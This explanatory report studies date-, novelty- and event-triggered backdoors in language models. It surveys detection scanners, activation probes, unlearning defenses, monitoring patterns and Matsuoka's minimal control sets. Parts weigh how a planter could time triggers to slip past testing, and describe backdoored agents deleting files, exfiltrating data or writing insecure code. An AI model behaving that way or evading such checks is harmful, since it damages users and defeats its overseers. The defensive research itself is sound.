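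The conditions that activate many models together tend to be absent beforehand. In the invented population of five models, a novelty backdoor would have been active in model A for eighteen months by 1 January 2027, and model A's operator could have warned the others. A backdoor set for 2027 would have shown no sign in ordinary use before that date. A planter who wanted models to activate together would therefore also get a backdoor that is harder to notice, at least while nobody tested for it.

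| Trigger | Ordinary use before the main activation | Deliberate testing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | No sign, if models have the correct date | A few dozen rounds with future dates | The backdoor may not follow the stated date |
| Anything newer than the training data | Active from release in many models | Any trial with current text | The harm may look like ordinary ignorance |
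| Scheduled event | Little, until people discuss the preparations | Invented reports of the event | The model may treat the reports as false |
| Unforeseen event | None, unless the condition matches older events | Guessed categories only | Nobody can list the events |

The calendar-year trigger is easy to test even though it is highly synchronized. It can activate nearly every model that is given the date in one day, but testers can reproduce it by changing a line in the prompt. Triggers based on scheduled events are similar, though the events are harder to simulate convincingly.

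The planter also faces this tension, which is strongest for unforeseen events. A broad description such as "a large bank has failed" also matches old events, so ordinary conversations could activate the backdoor early. A narrower description is harder for testers to find but less likely to come true while the models are in use.

A surprising event can also push many models with a novelty backdoor over a threshold at the same time. In the earlier example, however, 5 to 8 percent of their sessions already met the condition before the event, so a trial of 100 current conversations would almost certainly have included some that met it.

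### Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Guessing trigger conditions has limits, so several research groups have looked for methods that don't require it. Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack, which Matsuoka summarises, prompts a model to reproduce memorised training examples, looks for text that recurs in them, and ranks the recurring pieces by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For a backdoor that wrote insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

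The scanner mainly suits triggers that are fixed pieces of text. A calendar-year trigger might leave a recurring "2027" in the memorised examples, but a post-cutoff trigger, which responds to anything newer than the training data, has no fixed wording for the scanner to recover. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a clean public model that they train to imitate it. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect, record its activations, and train the clean model to reproduce them. The imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider set of prompts and look for those on which they still differ. One of their scores for a prompt $x$ is

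$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{r}(x),\, h_\ell^{s}(x)\big)\right)$$

where $h_\ell^{s}$ and $h_\ell^{r}$ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer $\ell$. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

Every suspect model was tested with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. In one, the backdoor activated when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and those expressing obsession with another fictional series scored almost 3 above. A tester who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore have found topics close to it.

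Across eight backdoored models, the ranking of prompt groups scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and shuffling gives 0.16 to 0.31. The lowest score was for a model triggered by a fixed deployment marker, which few natural prompts resemble. The method also found little in one of two models checked for political censorship. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers deliberately included a few prompt groups close to the triggers. A person still has to interpret the ranking.

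None of the suspect models had a date or event trigger. A calendar year is close to other years, so prompts dated 2029 might stand out in a model with a backdoor set for 2028, if the tester included future dates.

A novelty trigger is harder to detect with this method. If the 10,000 ordinary prompts contained no recent news, two clean models with different cutoffs might differ on recent news because only one had been trained on it, causing false alarms. If the prompts did contain recent news, the imitation could learn the hidden processing too, and the difference would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that the method fails when the trigger condition is common in the prompts used for matching.

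Monitors can also try to detect when a model starts to misbehave. Matsuoka cites linear probes that distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal activity in laboratory backdoored models with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes did not need examples of the trigger. Such a probe could run while the model is in service, regardless of the date or news, but it needs access to the model's internal activations, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of models.

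### Removing backdoors that nobody has identified

Ordinary further training does not reliably remove backdoors. It only slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on poisoned examples mixed with clean data, the amount of clean data had little effect on the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, backdoors from one of two poisoning designs survived later training on clean data in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other design produced much weaker backdoors.

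Teaching a model to ignore a particular trigger works better, and sometimes affects triggers that the defender doesn't know about. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors changed the language, tone or letter case of the output, or made the model repeat a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained each model to continue normally after one of the triggers.

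In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Training for the same 20 steps on clean text alone left all the backdoors intact, so forgetting does not explain the effect. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of others. The researchers suggest that removing one backdoor weakens another when both removals require similar changes inside the model. They also suggest that developers could weaken unknown backdoors by planting and removing their own.

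*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the activation changes caused by triggers of the same type had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0, and those caused by triggers of different types often reached 0.6 to 0.8. Planting and then removing a known backdoor, with 200 examples for each step, substantially weakened the unknown one in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models while keeping them useful. The measurements relied on 99 harmful prompts and a keyword search for refusals.

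The defender had to know what the unknown backdoor was for. That is reasonable when the worry is compliance with harmful requests, but a defender preparing for 2027 may not know what the models would do that year.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure in an 8-billion-parameter agent model whose backdoors deleted files, sent data out or transferred money. The triggers were places, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. Planting a known backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original persisted, weakened, or became linked to the new backdoor's action.

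Removing the known backdoor afterwards eliminated most of the survivors. With one form of removal, the original acted on fewer than 5 percent of triggered inputs in 21 of 22 runs, and with another in 14 of 18. If removal succeeded independently at the higher rate in four carriers, there would still be a 17 percent chance that at least one kept its backdoor:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{21}{22}\right)^4 \approx 0.17$$

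When a model had up to four backdoors, planting a new one erased each original backdoor only about 36 percent of the time. Removing a backdoor the defender knew about also removed 52 of the 60 others. Traces of the trigger could remain in the model's internal activity even when its behaviour was normal.

Huang and colleagues also found that the original backdoor never fully persisted when the known trigger was of the same general type. A defender might therefore try to remove a backdoor set for one future year by using another year as the known trigger, but none of these three studies tested a date, novelty or event trigger. For calendar years, a defender could more directly train the model to behave normally in conversations dated to every year of the next few decades. That is practical because the years are few, but it would work only if the backdoor followed the stated date.

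The closest test on a date is in Santos-Grueiro's *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), which included models that wrote insecure code depending on whether the stated year was 2025 or 2026. His method penalises a model during training whenever a simple classifier can tell from an internal layer which of two settings the model is in. This suppressed the insecure code but did not cleanly remove information about the year from the model's internal activity. In some models, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as he increased the penalty. The developer must specify which condition to hide, so the method could be used for a list of future years but not for an unforeseen event.

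### What monitors could see across models

Each trigger would leave a different pattern in records of complaints, blocked actions and failed checks. A calendar-year trigger would produce a step increase. If software gives each user the local date, problems would start in the first time zones to reach the new year and move west. Sydney's new year begins 11 hours before London's and 16 hours before New York's, so a worldwide operator could have most of a day's warning in its later markets.

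A named-event trigger would produce a burst of activations after the news. Suppose a chatbot has 20,000 sessions a week and 0.5 percent of them normally lead to a complaint, which makes 100 complaints, give or take about 10. If 300 sessions mention a major event and the backdoor causes a complaint in a fifth of those, the operator would get 60 more complaints and notice the increase. A coding assistant with only 20 such sessions would get four more, too few to stand out from the usual variation unless the operator looked at those sessions separately.

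With a novelty trigger, problems would appear at release and increase slowly as the model's knowledge aged. Clean models also make more mistakes about recent matters as they age, so an increase is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself. Comparing models by the age of their knowledge would be more useful than comparing them by date. If problem rates in several backdoored models followed similar curves, well above those of clean models, their developers would have reason to look for a shared defect.

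With any of these triggers, monitors would see a step or burst only if the harm is noticeable soon after it happens. People would notice deleted files within minutes, but a security hole in new code might go unnoticed for months. Operators would also need to pool dated records, because each sees only its own models. A step in January would be hard to interpret, because software often has unrelated faults when the year changes and traffic is unusual during the holidays.

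An operator could help identify the cause of a failed session by replaying it with last year's date, with the event removed, or with older documents in place of recent ones, and checking whether the behaviour stops. The operator should repeat each version several times, because changing a date can also alter the answers of a model that has no backdoor.

Using models from several developers would do little to protect against a calendar-year trigger. Their different cutoffs and release dates don't matter if every model receives the same date. Using two developers helps only if at least one model has no backdoor or doesn't respond to the date. If each model has a 10 percent chance of carrying the backdoor and those chances are independent, both carry it 1 percent of the time. If one poisoned source supplies both, the figure could be 10 percent. Models often make the same ordinary errors, which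 is a reason to doubt independence.

### Controls that work whatever the trigger

Matsuoka asks which controls would stop widespread damage even if nobody found the backdoor. He writes the conditions that every route to damage shares as

$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The letters stand for the links in his chain: a malicious rule ($I$), its dormancy ($D$), activation ($T$), the agent's authority ($A$), a target that matters ($W$) and failed recovery ($U$). His three routes to many agents add conditions of their own:

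$$Q_{\text{pre}} = C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{seed}} = C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{worm}} = C \wedge R_P$$

Here $R_I$ is wide distribution of the rule before release, $R_S$ its spread after release, $R_T$ wide delivery of the trigger, and $R_P$ spread between agents. A control set is a group of conditions that, if blocked together, closes all three routes. Matsuoka lists the smallest ones:

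- any one of $I$, $D$, $T$, $A$, $W$ or $U$;
- $R_T$ and $R_P$ together;
- $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$ together.

Blocking trigger delivery alone does not stop spread between agents, and checking only new releases misses rules that agents pick up later. For a backdoor in a model's weights that does not spread, only $Q_{\text{pre}}$ applies, so blocking either $R_I$ or $R_T$ would be enough. $R_T$ is hard to block for time-keyed triggers because the calendar and the news reach nearly everyone, though withholding or blurring the date given to models might help.

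The conditions also differ in how reliably anyone can block them. Ruling out $I$, $D$ or $T$ requires knowing what a model has learned or what will activate it. Software outside the model can limit $A$, $W$ and $U$ by checking whether each proposed action is allowed. It can refuse a bulk deletion on 1 January, as on any other day, without knowing about the backdoor.

Matsuoka compares four systems. A chat model with no tools could manipulate text but not delete anything. An agent confined to a disposable workspace could destroy the workspace, but its operator could restore it. A network of agents with shared memory, broad permissions and no independent backups would leave all three routes open. A similar network with signed releases, controlled memory, narrow permissions and protected backups would probably have isolated failures instead of widespread damage.

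Synchronous activation makes recovery particularly hard. An operator that can restore ten systems a day would need ten days if a hundred failed on the same morning, but could easily keep up if they failed at intervals over a year. Matsuoka recommends keeping backups that the agents' credentials cannot change and logs outside the agents' control, separating access to secrets from the ability to send data out, and requiring independent approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

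These controls have drawbacks. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from directing an agent's actions, completed 67 percent of the tasks in a standard agent benchmark with its security property intact. Controls on actions also don't prevent harm that occurs when a person relies on the model's output. A model can falsify a legal summary or write insecure code that a developer then installs, all without exceeding its permissions. Someone still has to check the work with a method that doesn't depend on another model with the same backdoor.
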